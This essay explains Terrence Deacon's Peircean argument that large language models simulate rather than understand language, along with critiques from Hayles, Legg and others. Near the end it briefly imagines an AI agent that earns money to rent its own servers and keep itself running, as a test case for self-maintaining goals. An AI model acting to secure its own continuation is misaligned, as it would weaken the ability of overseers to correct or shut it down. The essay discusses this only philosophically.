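# Terrence Deacon on Why Large Language Models Do Not Understand

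## What theory of signs and minds does Deacon start from?

Terrence Deacon is an American anthropologist and neuroscientist, emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote *The Symbolic Species* (1997), on how language and the human brain evolved together, and *Incomplete Nature* (2012), on how mind could arise from matter. Since 2023, when he spoke on the subject at New York University, he has argued that programs such as ChatGPT simulate intelligence but understand nothing. His argument rests on views about signs that he held long before such programs existed. He recalled on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, in *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, that he came across the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) in the 1970s, wrote his undergraduate thesis on him, and went to Harvard hoping to read his unpublished papers. He never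 got to them, and he moved into neuroscience. He told Preosti, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Brain and the Evolution of Language*, that his doctoral research traced the connections in monkey brains that correspond to the human language areas. Later he transplanted neurons between species to learn how growing brains wire themselves. His doctoral work left him puzzled about why monkeys don't talk, since they have much the same connections as people, though in different proportions. He went back to Peirce to explain what monkeys lack.

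A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a network of adjustable numbers (weights) that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network mixes these lists layer by layer, so the list for "bank" changes depending on whether it appears near "river" or "loan". It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens, using a procedure that adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer can check, such as working code. Many current models also take in images and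 sound, and carry out long tasks by operating other software.

### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce's theory begins with a three-part relation in which a mark or sound (the sign) stands for something (its object) only through a response in whoever takes it as a sign. Peirce called that response the interpretant, and the whole process semiosis. The response can be an image, another word, a feeling, or an act such as running for cover. It follows that nothing inside a sign fixes what it refers to. De Villiers (2007) draws out this consequence in *Why Peirce matters*, and Deacon relies on it above all.

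Peirce then sorted signs by how they connect with their objects. An icon refers by likeness. Deacon's example, in an interview with the podcaster Nick Jikomes, is the smiley face typed with a colon and a bracket. An index refers by a regular or physical connection, as the smell of smoke refers to fire. A symbol, typically a word, refers by convention. These are ways of reading a sign more than kinds of object, and the same thing can be read in all three ways. Smoke can be an icon of a cloud because it looks like one, and it is an index of fire. White smoke from the Vatican chimney is also a symbol that the cardinals have chosen a pope, which nobody could work out by studying the smoke.

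Deacon's own contribution in *The Symbolic Species* is the claim that a creature cannot read indices unless it can read icons, and cannot read symbols unless it can read indices. Reading an icon takes an animal almost no effort. A bird that scans a tree trunk and passes over a moth with bark-patterned wings has taken the moth for more bark. All recognition works this way, by treating a new thing as another case of an old one. An index takes some learning. An animal learns that smoke indicates fire because today's smell resembles earlier smells, the fires it remembers resemble one another, and the pairing of smoke with fire resembles earlier pairings. Each of these likenesses is an icon, so the index consists of icons in a particular arrangement. Port (1999), in *Terrence Deacon on Human Signs and Symbols*, reduces the scheme to the rule that two or more icons make an index, and two or more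 indices make a symbol.

For Deacon, the common-sense picture of a word as a sound paired with a thing describes only an index. A rat can learn that the sound "food" precedes a pellet, but the link lasts only as long as the pellets keep coming. Words can keep their meaning without such a correlation, which is how people can understand "unicorn" without having met one. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, which Deacon uses in a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Deacon on the Symbolic Species*, the cry stops indicating wolves, but the word keeps its meaning. Words also depend on each other, whereas a rat's associations with a bell and with a light hardly affect each other. In passages that Port (1999) collected in *Excerpts from Terrence Deacon 'The Symbolic Species'*, Deacon ties this to the old distinction between sense (for him, a word's relations to other words) and reference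 (the things it picks out). He holds that speakers use the sense to find the reference, not the other way round.

Learning a first symbol therefore means reorganising memory. The learner starts with many separate associations, notices a regularity in how the signs combine, and can then drop most of the associations and rebuild them from the pattern. This is hard because the learner cannot see the pattern until it knows many signs, and because it must stop relying on the correlations it started with. Deacon's dog has not made this shift. When it hears "walk", it expects to go out, even if he is talking about a wok or yesterday's walk.

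Deacon described the same step to Preosti and colleagues in terms of grounding, the connection of signs to the things they are about. Icons and indices carry some clue to their objects, but words carry none, so children spend their first year pointing, reaching and exchanging objects, and use those grounded signs to work out the ungrounded ones. Much of Deacon's later argument about machines depends on this layering, because a language model extracts relations between words from text without taking part in the pointing and exchanging that ground words for children.

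### Sherman and Austin

Deacon illustrates the move from index to symbol mainly with two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin. In the 1970s the psychologists Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh taught them to communicate with lexigrams, keys marked with arbitrary designs. They used a variation of the keyboard that an earlier chimpanzee, Lana, had learned on, according to the encyclopedia article *Language Learning*.

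In Deacon's telling, the trainers began with six lexigrams. Two served as verbs, one for dispensing solid food and one for pouring a drink, and four named particular foods and drinks. The trainers taught each correct pair separately and rewarded it. The chimpanzees learned the pairs, but when they had all the keys in front of them at once, they repeated the pair they had learned last or strung keys together regardless of sense. Six keys allow thirty ordered pairs of different keys, of which only four were right, and nothing in the training had taught the animals that the other twenty-six were wrong. So the trainers went through the wrong combinations too, withholding the reward until the animals gave them up. After this long training, when the trainers introduced a new food with a new key, Sherman and Austin combined the key with the correct verb at once or after a few errors.

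In a later and more telling test, reported in *Reference*, Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980) taught the chimpanzees Sherman, Austin and Lana to label three edible things as "food" and three inedible things as "tool". They then showed the chimpanzees lexigrams for other objects, without the objects themselves, and asked for the category. They ran the test blind, to avoid giving cues, and counted the first trial with each item, so that rewards could not have taught the answer. Sherman and Austin categorised numerous items correctly. Lana failed, although she had learned the six training labels as well as they had. The experimenters concluded from her case that an ape can "emulate human usage without comprehending" what the signs represent.

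Deacon interprets this as the difference between index and symbol. Lana had learned her vocabulary pair by pair, so she had no basis for classifying a new item that had never been paired with "food" or "tool". Sherman and Austin had learned how lexigrams relate to one another, so they could fit a new one into that system straight away. In a second experiment, Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen reported in *Linguistically mediated tool use and exchange by chimpanzees* (1978) that two chimpanzees asked each other for tools by lexigram, and that each picked out the requested tool from six. This shows communication, but it gives Deacon's reading only limited support, because an animal that had merely linked each key to one tool could do the same without using the lexigrams as symbols.

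Even the category test has a simpler explanation. A chimpanzee that sees the lexigram for an orange may recall oranges, recall eating them, and press "food", all by association and without a system of symbols. Three animals with different training histories are not enough evidence to settle the question. Atkin, in *Icon, Index, and Symbol*, reports the opposite conclusion, that chimpanzees handling symbols never get beyond using them as indices. Deacon told Jikomes that other species tend to take words only as indices and for some reason cannot cross the threshold to symbols. If Sherman and Austin did cross it with a great deal of help, his own example contradicts so strong a claim.

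### A quarrel over the word "symbol"

*The semiotic life cycle and The Symbolic Species* (2015) reports considerable criticism of the scheme from Peirce scholars, most commonly of how Deacon applies the trichotomy. In *The meaning of meaning in biology and cognitive science*, Sonesson (2006) finds Deacon convincing except in his use of semiotic terms. There, he thinks Deacon treats two separate questions as one: whether a creature takes one thing as standing for another, distinct thing, and whether the connection between them is conventional. A child who lets a pebble stand for a sweet knows that the two are distinct and connects them by convention. A child who lets a feather stand for a bird also knows that the two are distinct, but relies on a natural connection.

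Deacon holds that only symbols refer in the special way that words do, so he cannot easily classify the feather. He has the same difficulty with a portrait, which surely refers to its sitter more as a name does than as a laugh refers to a joke. Yet he is willing to count etiquette and rule-governed games as languages in a broad sense, and Sonesson objects that a rule of etiquette is not about anything. The same confusion obscures a question about vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Deacon classes the calls as indices, but Sonesson asks whether the monkeys take a call as anything other than part of the situation that also contains the predator.

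Deacon has an answer to some of this. He told Jikomes that when a rat learns that a light means water, the link is entirely arbitrary, but the light is still an index because the rat has learned a correlation. Arbitrariness is therefore not enough to make a symbol. A symbol needs a place in a system of signs, and Sonesson allows that this may be what defines symbols for Deacon. In a later paper on signs in the brain, Deacon also treats icon, index and symbol as phases of a single interpretive process, which makes the borders between them matter less. The feather and the portrait are still awkward cases for the hierarchy. It is more persuasive as an account of how words come to refer to things in the world than as a classification of everything that refers, but Deacon's argument about language models needs only the account of words.

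The linguist Stephen Cowley raised another objection in 2002, that Deacon pictures brains as processing words as inner tokens. In a full reply, De Villiers argues that Deacon calls the pairing of a token with an object an index, and that for Deacon, understanding a word is a learned response that draws on many brain regions at once. The exchange matters for machines because if Deacon did locate meaning in stored tokens, he would have trouble explaining why a computer that stores them should lack meaning.

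### Information and absence

Deacon first turned to Peirce because something was missing from the information theory of the 1970s. He distinguishes three senses of "information". The first comes from the American engineer Claude Shannon, who measured how much a signal reduces uncertainty. A signal with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so rare signals carry more than common ones. The second sense is what the signal is about, and the third is the difference it makes to somebody.

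A stranger watching the Vatican chimney, with no idea what goes on beneath it, has counted four puffs of black smoke for every white one. If the ratio holds, white smoke has a probability of one in five and carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Black smoke carries about 0.3 bits, and the average is about 0.7 bits a puff. Her figures would be equally correct if the smoke announced football results or came from a faulty boiler. She could not learn from her tally that white smoke means a new pope. Once somebody explains that, she still does not know how much the news matters, which differs between a tourist and a cardinal who has just lost the election.

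Deacon thinks that Shannon's measure nonetheless contains a clue to the other two senses. A white puff is informative because the smoke could have been black. He generalises this point using the term "constraint", by which he means the possibilities that a process does not realise. A system that does everything open to it is chaotic. If some of those possibilities are closed off, it becomes more regular and predictable, and so acquires form. *Incomplete Nature* accordingly opens with a chapter numbered zero, on absence, and Deacon likes to cite a verse of the *Tao Te Ching* about a wheel whose thirty spokes meet at a hub, where the empty space makes the wheel useful.

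Deacon hopes this idea can overcome Descartes' division of the world into extended matter and unextended mind. He thinks Descartes mistook constraints, which are part of the physical world, for a second substance. "There is no constraint that's not embodied," he said on Hunger for Wholeness. The hole in the wheel's hub has no weight and is made of nothing, but it has a size and a position, affects what the wheel can do, and cannot outlast the wheel. Meaning would be physical in the same way.

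The comparison gives Deacon only part of what he needs, because constraints are everywhere, even in crystals, which interpret nothing. Constraints make a message possible but don't explain who reads it or why the reader should care. To explain that, Deacon needs a system that has something to lose, and he looks for one among the processes he calls teleodynamic, which work to preserve their own organisation.

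## Why does Deacon say that ChatGPT does not understand?

Deacon applied this theory to the new chatbots in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 March he gave a talk at New York University titled "In the shadow of Descartes", and the next day he debated AI with N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who thinks that computers can take part in making meaning. Coble (2023), in *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event*, reproduces Deacon's abstract, which discusses computing in general and doesn't mention chatbots. In it, Deacon criticizes two assumptions that he thinks obscure how computing relates to thinking. The first is that information is merely a property of signals, which leaves out what a signal is about and to whom it matters. The second is that a symbol is a conventional token mapped onto a thing, which Deacon calls "a caricature of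 linguistic reference". He ends by proposing to replace Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" with "I feel therefore I'm real." Because his argument is about computing in general, a better chatbot would not by itself answer it.

He discussed language models again in February 2024 with Jikomes, on Mind & Matter's *Evolution, Language, Domestication, Symbolic Cognition, AI & Large Language Models*. He put his view most plainly in 2025 on Hunger for Wholeness, where he called "artificial intelligence" a terrible name for what is really "the simulation of intelligence". "There's no truth or falsity there," he said, except what people impose. In the second half of that interview, *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, he said he has the subtitle "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute" in mind for a later book.

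A harsher phrase appeared in May 2026 in the title of The Trajectory's *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"*. The host, Daniel Faggella, writes in his summary that, in Deacon's view, the models simulate language convincingly without wanting or knowing anything, or caring what is true. The wording is Faggella's, but it fits what Deacon had said the year before.

### The argument

Deacon's remarks about chatbots are mostly brief and spoken. Together with his theory of signs, they add up to roughly this argument:

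1. A mark refers to something only if an interpreter takes it as a sign of that thing.
2. To take marks as symbols, an interpreter must also be able to read the icons and indices beneath them, and it must matter to the interpreter whether it reads them correctly.
3. Developers train a language model on the symbols alone, and nothing matters to the model.
4. So the model interprets nothing, and people supply whatever reference, truth and value its output has.

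Premise 1 comes from Peirce, and the conclusion is close to Deacon's own words. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which combines the layering of signs from *The Symbolic Species* with the idea from *Incomplete Nature* that an interpreter needs something to lose. A critic could accept either idea without the other.

Suppose Anna sniffs a carton and tells her flatmate Ben, "The milk is sour." The smell is an index of the bacteria producing it. Anna recognises it because it resembles sour milk she has smelled before, so she is also reading it as an icon. Ben hasn't smelled the milk, but he can see which carton she is holding, and he drinks his coffee black. If Anna is wrong, he has gone without milk for no reason.

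Now suppose Ben types the same sentence into a chatbot. The network's numbers for "sour" shift towards curdled food and away from bad moods, and the program replies that he shouldn't drink the milk but might still be able to use it in pancakes. The advice is sensible, but if Anna had a cold and the milk is fresh, the program would compute the same probabilities, and nothing in it would have gone wrong. The mistake would affect Ben, who would use good milk in pancakes when he could have drunk it.

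A defender of the chatbot can correctly point out that Ben, too, has the same thoughts when he hears Anna's report whether it is true or false. So the difference between Ben and the chatbot must lie in what Ben can do next. He can sniff the carton, and he has a reason to, because he is going to drink the milk.

### A solar system without gravity

Deacon explains what he means by "simulation" with a comparison to a program that simulates the solar system. The program stores numbers for each body's position, velocity and mass. To move the earth, it uses Newton's law to compute the acceleration caused by the sun's pull, which is *GM/r²*, where *G* is a constant, *M* the sun's mass and *r* the distance between them. This comes to about 0.006 metres per second squared. The program then updates the earth's position and velocity and repeats the calculation. Astronomers can predict eclipses this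 way, but as Deacon told Hunger for Wholeness, "there is no gravity in this simulation". There is no mass in it either, only numbers that represent mass.

The comparison also illustrates his point that people impose the meaning. In classical physics, opposite electric charges attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, just as gravity does. If a physicist relabels the constants, a simulation that described a planet circling the sun will describe one charge circling another. Nothing in the computer determines which one the simulation is about. Deacon sees a chatbot's text the same way, as a pattern that people connect to the world.

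But some simulations do contain what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds 7 and 5 to get 12, and a simulated chess player makes real chess moves. Deacon is right about chatbots if understanding resembles gravity, but if it resembles addition, a good enough simulation of understanding would be understanding. We can't tell from his comparison which one understanding resembles, because he chose gravity as his example.

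Deacon could press the point using a distinction that the philosopher Catherine Legg, in *Peirce and Generative AI*, borrows from James Fetzer, between marks that are meaningful for a system and marks that are meaningful for its users. The voltages in a calculator are numbers only for its users, which is fine because nobody needs sums to mean anything to the calculator. The dispute is over whether a machine's understanding could also exist only for its users. Deacon thinks it couldn't, since to understand something is to have it be a sign to oneself. This is persuasive for understanding a warning or an insult, but less so for seeing that one line of algebra follows from another, because it is hard to say what a machine that got this right every time would lack.

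### Words without a world

Critics can use Deacon's own account of symbols against him, because it makes reference depend on the relations between words, and language models are extremely good at those. Legg describes an early demonstration with Word2Vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result very close to the list for "queen", though nobody had programmed in any facts about royalty or sex. A language model seems to have symbols without the icons and indices beneath them, the reverse of Deacon's dog, which has icons and indices but can't reach symbols.

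Deacon replies that the top layer does not exist on its own. In the New York abstract he writes that reference to absent things is "dependent on and grows out of an iconic and indexical pragmatic context". "Dependent on" and "grows out of" are separate claims. The second is about history, and the text that developers feed to a model has the right history, because the people who wrote it had smelled milk. Deacon therefore needs "dependent on" to mean that each user of a word must have some grounding of their own. Otherwise a model could inherit its grounding from the people who wrote its training text.

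People do use many words for things they have never experienced. Someone blind from birth can talk sensibly about scarlet, and we can talk about Aristotle though nobody alive has met him. Deacon can answer that speakers connect these words to others that they have grounded in their own experience. That seems right, but it concedes that a speaker needs direct contact with the world for only some words. How much contact is enough is then an open question, and engineers can give language models more of it.

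Developers have been adding icons and indices. Many current models also train on images, and a photograph is an icon because it looks like its subject and an index because light from the subject produced it. An engineer could also put an acidity probe in Ben's carton and give the chatbot its readings. Fresh cow's milk has a pH of about 6.7 and curdles at around 4.6, so the chatbot's verdict would vary with the milk, and it could withdraw a wrong one. Developers would no longer be giving a system like this only symbols.

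Deacon could still reply that the probe's voltage depends on the acid whether or not anyone reads it, and that this correlation becomes a sign only for something that responds to it as one. The chatbot turns the reading into more numbers, and it loses nothing if the milk spoils. Pictures and probes therefore weaken his argument about the layering of signs, but not his requirement that signs matter to the interpreter, which he traces to the way living things maintain themselves.

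### Must the machine have something at stake?

Hayles criticized that requirement before ChatGPT existed, in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019). She accepts much of Deacon's account of how signs arose in living things, and thinks it explains the origin of meaning better than her own framework does. But she finds a "blind spot" in it about computers. She calls Deacon's assumption that only an autonomous being can be cognitive "biologism", a faulty extension of biological reasoning to machines. Organisms had to evolve their constraints, she argues, whereas engineers build a computer's constraints into its logic gates. The designers' purposes play the role that survival and reproduction play in evolution. Computers therefore develop through partnership with people, in what she calls cognitive assemblages, where interpretations and meanings pass between the two.

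Hayles takes up language models directly in a later article, *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, where she defines cognition as a process that "interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". For organisms she lists five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. Interpreting involves selecting among options, so it can go wrong, which excludes simple feedback devices such as thermostats. Organisms that meet her standard include the Cornish mallow, a plant that turns its leaves in the night to face the coming sunrise, and tree-frog embryos that hatch early when a snake attacks the eggs. To see what ChatGPT could do, she asked it to interpret Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet*, a story famous for its ambiguity. She argues that ChatGPT's texts are more than probable strings of words, and that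 language models have cognitive capabilities.

This contradicts Deacon less than it appears to. Hayles reserves "thinking" for conscious activity, and she largely agrees with him that, as far as anyone knows, only humans can sustain abstract thought in symbols. Her definition also contains the word "meaning", so a reader who believes that meaning requires something at stake will read that requirement into it.

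The assemblage is her better argument. Ben has the stakes and the chatbot does much of the work, and together they may interpret the sentence about the milk quite well. Deacon could accept this, since he told Hunger for Wholeness that people must recognise how differently brains and computers work if they are to "meld them synergistically". The remaining dispute is whether the machine's share of the work counts as cognition. A single neuron doesn't understand English either, but that doesn't prove it contributes nothing to understanding.

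### Legg and the logical "must"

Legg starts from Peirce, as Deacon does, but reaches a less permanent verdict. In her chapter for Lane's *Pragmatism revisited* (2026), she holds that meaning lies in how a community goes on using a sign. She imagines finding a bright pink beetle and naming it *Lamprima roseata*. The name becomes a genuine sign only if others adopt it for similar beetles. At first it is an index that connects her with the specimen. Descriptions such as "bright pink" serve as icons, and they grow into general symbols as other people find more beetles and correct her first impressions.

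Early AI researchers tried to fix meanings in advance with hand-coded definitions, and Legg thinks this is why their systems failed. Language models draw instead on how people use words, and she credits them with capturing a form of symbolicity. Deacon can't agree, because in his scheme a system must have icons and indices before it can have symbols. For Legg, the three kinds of sign do different jobs, and a system may have one without the others.

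She thinks chatbots make things up because they lack indices. As evidence, she quotes OpenAI's admission in 2022 that at one stage of training there was "currently no source of truth". Developers have since supplied a partial source of truth by rewarding answers that a computer can check.

In an exchange that Richmond (2025) forwarded to a mailing list on Peirce, a critic made a related argument to Legg that coding agents already have causal contact with the world, because the code they write runs and changes things. Legg replied that real coupling is a continuous loop. If a yellow chair in front of her turned into a yellow snake, she would react and revise her beliefs, whereas code that somebody tests later is "not entirely dynamic". Today's agents run their code, read the error messages and revise it within one task. The loop is still not continuous, but the difference is one of degree,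 and engineers can keep reducing it. Legg's wording is consistent with this, since she writes that models do not "yet" fully interpret signs.

Her other complaint concerns icons. Peirce's icons include any structure whose parts relate to one another as the parts of its object do, which is how a map represents a country. The critic on the mailing list thought that a language model is itself an icon of this kind, a vast diagram of language. Legg answered that it lacks the "structural hardness" by which one part of a structure forces another part to be a certain way. Her main example is logic. She argues that a person who grasps a statement sees that it and its denial cannot both be true, while a model has only the pattern that the two rarely appear together, "but that might change". Her evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT told two researchers that Romeo kills himself at the end of the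 play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. On a test of propositional logic, ChatGPT scored 48% and its successor GPT-4 scored 64%.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove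 the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

Legg's point about logic has not held up as a claim about what large language models can do. She could reply that Lean supplied the hardness, because it rejects any step that doesn't follow. But Lean only checked the steps, and something still had to come up with ones that would pass. By Alpöge's account, near the end Claude did that far faster than he did. Legg also writes that the discipline of logic is as much moral as mathematical, because it involves recoiling from contradiction, and the proof doesn't bear on that claim.

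Deacon's premises all concern what kind of thing a model is, not how well it performs. His argument would be in trouble if it relied on chatbots making mistakes that an understanding person would avoid. He could even use the proof to support his view. Lean checked every line, and nobody supposes that Lean understands prime numbers, so a machine can handle correct mathematics without understanding it. It was people who posed the hypothesis and wanted to know whether it was true.

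The term "deep fake" suits a claim of this kind. A faked video could match a genuine recording in every pixel and would still be fake, because no camera was there, and better software would only produce a better fake. The comparison fails for mathematics, because a valid proof is a real proof no matter what produced it, and there is no original for it to counterfeit. Most people use "intelligence" to mean the ability to do work like this, so "fake intelligence" poorly describes a system that has done it. Deacon's denial that the system understands or cares is easier to defend.

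It is fair to ask what evidence could count against Deacon's view. He accepts performance as evidence of understanding in the case of the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin, who sorted new lexigrams correctly on the first trial. A language model would easily pass a written version of that test. Deacon can defend treating the two cases differently because the chimpanzees already had senses and needs, so the test only had to detect the one requirement in doubt. But then the test can't show that senses and needs are necessary, and he needs separate evidence for that.

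Some evidence could come from inside the models. If researchers showed that a model contains a structure that maps some part of the world, and that it uses this map to correct its own output, it would be hard to maintain that the model has only relations between words. Testing whether understanding requires stakes would take something more like an experiment, comparing two machines that differ only in that one has to keep itself going. If the machine with something to lose learned to use words in ways the other couldn't, Deacon would have strong support. If the two did equally well at everything, he could still insist that only one of them understood, but he could no longer use the stakes to explain anything that understanding enables a creature to do.

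## What would a machine need to have goals of its own?

Deacon starts with heat and chemistry to explain how anything comes to have something to lose. In *Incomplete Nature*, he sorts physical processes into three levels, each built from the one below. He has since developed the theory with the philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas.

### Sugar, whirlpools and living things

Sugar in a cup of tea spreads until the tea is equally sweet everywhere. Deacon calls such processes homeodynamic. They follow the second law of thermodynamics, under which an isolated system runs down towards equilibrium, a state with no differences left to even out. The sugar has an end point but no goal. Deacon and García-Valdecasas point out in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023) that nothing does any work to pull it there.

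Processes on the next level, which Deacon calls morphodynamic, create order while energy flows through them. When you pull the plug in a bath, water that had been moving at random begins to circle the drain. Deacon told Jikomes that if you keep breaking up the whirlpool with your hand, the bath empties slightly more slowly. The whirlpool therefore speeds up the loss of the water it depends on. Living things need self-organising processes to build their bodies, but they can't let those processes run to the end.

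Teleodynamic processes create order too, but they also preserve the conditions for creating it. Deacon thinks this became possible when two self-organising processes joined, so that each supplied what the other needed and stopped it from running out. Even a bacterium contains thousands of linked reactions, too many for anyone to disentangle, so since 2006 Deacon has worked with an imaginary system simpler than a virus, called the autogen.

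### The autogen

An autogen needs two catalysts, X and Y. Catalysts are molecules that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. X helps turn one raw material into Y, and Y helps turn another into X. If each molecule makes one of the other kind every minute, a single pair becomes two pairs after one minute, four after two and 1,024 after ten. On its own, this growth would use up the raw materials, and the catalysts would drift apart until they rarely met.

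The reaction that makes X also produces a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins of many viruses do. Without the reaction, shell-building would stall too, because each molecule that joins the shell leaves fewer in the surrounding water, until molecules drop off as fast as they join.

Each process solves the other's problem. The catalysts keep replacing the shell molecules, so the shell can grow until it closes. Shells form fastest where the catalysts are most active, so they tend to close around some X and Y. Inside, the catalysts can't drift apart or use up the raw material outside. The reactions stop, and the autogen sits inert.

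In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) describe what happens when an autogen's shell cracks. If raw material is nearby, the catalysts spill out and start making each other again, along with new shell molecules, until a shell closes around them. With enough surplus, two shells may form instead of one, which means the autogen has reproduced. But if the catalysts scatter before a shell can form, the autogen is gone, even though all its molecules still exist.

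After several repairs an autogen may contain none of its original molecules, but its catalysis and shell-building still depend on each other. This mutual dependence is a constraint in Deacon's sense. He and García-Valdecasas regard it as a minimal self, because each repair restores it and a failed repair destroys it. The self's goal is to be whole again, a state that neither process would reach alone. Because the self can be lost permanently, things can go well or badly for it. A crack does no lasting harm where raw material is plentiful, but it is fatal in pure water. Deacon told Jikomes that in the world of chemistry and physics before life, "there are no good or bad chemical processes."

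The autogen was still hypothetical in the 2024 paper. García-Valdecasas and Deacon offer it as a design that uses kinds of reaction common in living things and is detailed enough for chemists to test.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon can agree with a sceptic that each step of the repair is ordinary chemistry moving towards equilibrium, since a catalyst only speeds up reactions that could happen anyway. Their claim is about how the steps are linked. When a reviewer asked whether a hurricane has a goal in their sense, they answered that it does nothing to resist running down. This is a real difference in organisation between a hurricane and an autogen. It is less clear that "benefit" is the right word for what happens to an autogen, which they themselves say has no semblance of subjectivity.

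### What this would require of a machine

If the autogen is the simplest thing with a goal, a machine with goals of its own would have to meet three conditions:

1. It does physical work, without which it would fall apart.
2. The work preserves the machine's own organisation, including its ability to do the work.
3. Its signs bear on that upkeep, so that misreading one can put the machine's existence at risk.

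These conditions are inferences from Deacon's theory. His direct comments about machines are mostly about why present ones fall short. "Machines aren't involved in their own existence," he told Jikomes. The cogs in a clock do nothing to produce or maintain cogs, and the same is true of the logic gates in a computer, whereas a neuron is always working to keep itself alive. He added that an organism begins as a single working cell and differentiates into parts, while engineers assemble machines from separate parts. He said nobody yet knows how to make a machine's information develop the way an organism does, though he doesn't think it's impossible. Developing by differentiation can't be a further condition for having a goal, because the autogen forms from separate molecules, but Deacon may still consider it necessary for thought.

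The Trajectory interviewed Deacon in 2026 for a series on which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Faggella's summary applies Deacon's verdict only to current language models, which it describes as "not living or meaning-making systems". It lists teleodynamics and embodiment among the topics, but gives no conditions that a future machine would have to meet.

A thermostat meets none of the three. It switches on a furnace to keep a room at 20 degrees, but the furnace's work maintains the warmth of the room, not the thermostat, which would last just as well at 5 degrees. A bacterium meets all three. It swims towards sugar and burns it to rebuild its own membrane and proteins, including the proteins that detect sugar. It can also make mistakes. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and wastes energy on them.

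Suppose a user asks a language model agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. Chips in a data centre use electricity for every token, but a company pays for the electricity and technicians replace the chips. Between tasks, the model's weights stay unchanged on a disk without any activity. The agent loses nothing if it books the wrong date, even if the user misses a wedding as a result.

A harder case is an agent that earns money online to rent its own servers because its operator has told it to stay in business. If it misread an invoice, it could be switched off. People would still provide the servers, but that need not rule out goals of its own, since a tapeworm's host provides nearly everything it needs. Deacon's best reply would be that the operator could change the goal back to booking flights and the agent would run as before. Nobody could replace an autogen's goal this way, because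 its tendency to restore its own arrangement is part of that arrangement.

A robot that recharges itself and replaces its worn motors from a storeroom comes closer to having goals of its own, since its work preserves it. It still depends on a factory for the motors. But an autogen also depends on ready-made raw material, so the two differ only in degree, and a robot that made more and more of its own parts would eventually meet the conditions. Johannes Jaeger, a researcher and philosopher with views close to Deacon's, said on Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026) that nothing is good or bad for a thing that doesn't have to work to keep existing. He accepts that engineers could one day build self-maintaining hardware, but thinks they are nowhere near doing so.

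### From staying alive to meaning something

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that Deacon had explained how a thought can be about anything. Reviewing *Incomplete Nature* in the London Review of Books in 2012, he found "more than a whiff of circularity". He argued that a mechanism with a function is supposed to do something, and that Deacon therefore can't explain goals while taking aboutness for granted.

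The autogen partly answers this, because a chemist could describe the catalysts and the shell without mentioning what anything is about. García-Valdecasas and Deacon then argue that the arrangement represents itself, in the same sense that biologists say DNA represents a protein, because it carries a form from one set of molecules to the next. They mean this literally, but it is very different from a thought about the weather. They concede that an autogen can represent outside things only as not itself. It is also hard to see how an autogen could be mistaken, since if its shell cracked in pure water, that would be bad luck rather than a misjudgement.

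A variant whose shell loosens when raw material sticks to it would tend to open in places where it could rebuild. A useless look-alike molecule could fool it, much as indigestible chemicals fool *E. coli*, so it makes sense to say that the shell responds to a sign of something else and can get it wrong. Self-maintenance can therefore supply a standard of right and wrong, but a system needs additional mechanisms to refer to the world.

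Fodor preferred to explain aboutness by a thought's causal relations to the things it is about. A computer can't think about the weather, he wrote, but a robot might if it were "properly embedded in the world". He also observed that a tree's rings indicate its age without being about its age. The rings are causally related to the age, so being properly embedded must involve more than a causal connection. Deacon's requirement that something be at stake is one candidate for what else is needed.

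Natural selection is another possible source of purpose. Some philosophers hold that hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. If they are right, training might give a language model purposes of its own, since it keeps the changes to the weights that improve the model's score. Deacon and García-Valdecasas object that selection depends on reproduction, and that organisms must already do organised work to reproduce. This is a good reason to think selection wasn't the original source of purpose, but it doesn't rule out selection creating new purposes when something else does that work, as engineers and their computers do in training.

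### Levin's wider circle

Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies, attributes goals far more freely than Deacon does. The two debated this in 2025. The philosopher Matt Segall reports in Footnotes2Plato's *Goals Go All the Way Down* that for Levin, any system that can make errors already has a norm it can fail to meet. Levin cited models of simple gene networks that can learn, and said that people can train even a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. Deacon asked who the beneficiary was. Segall writes in Footnotes2Plato's *A Biophilosophical Dialogue* (2025) that Levin attributes cognition even to thermostats, while Deacon insists that computation differs fundamentally from the way living bodies take shape.

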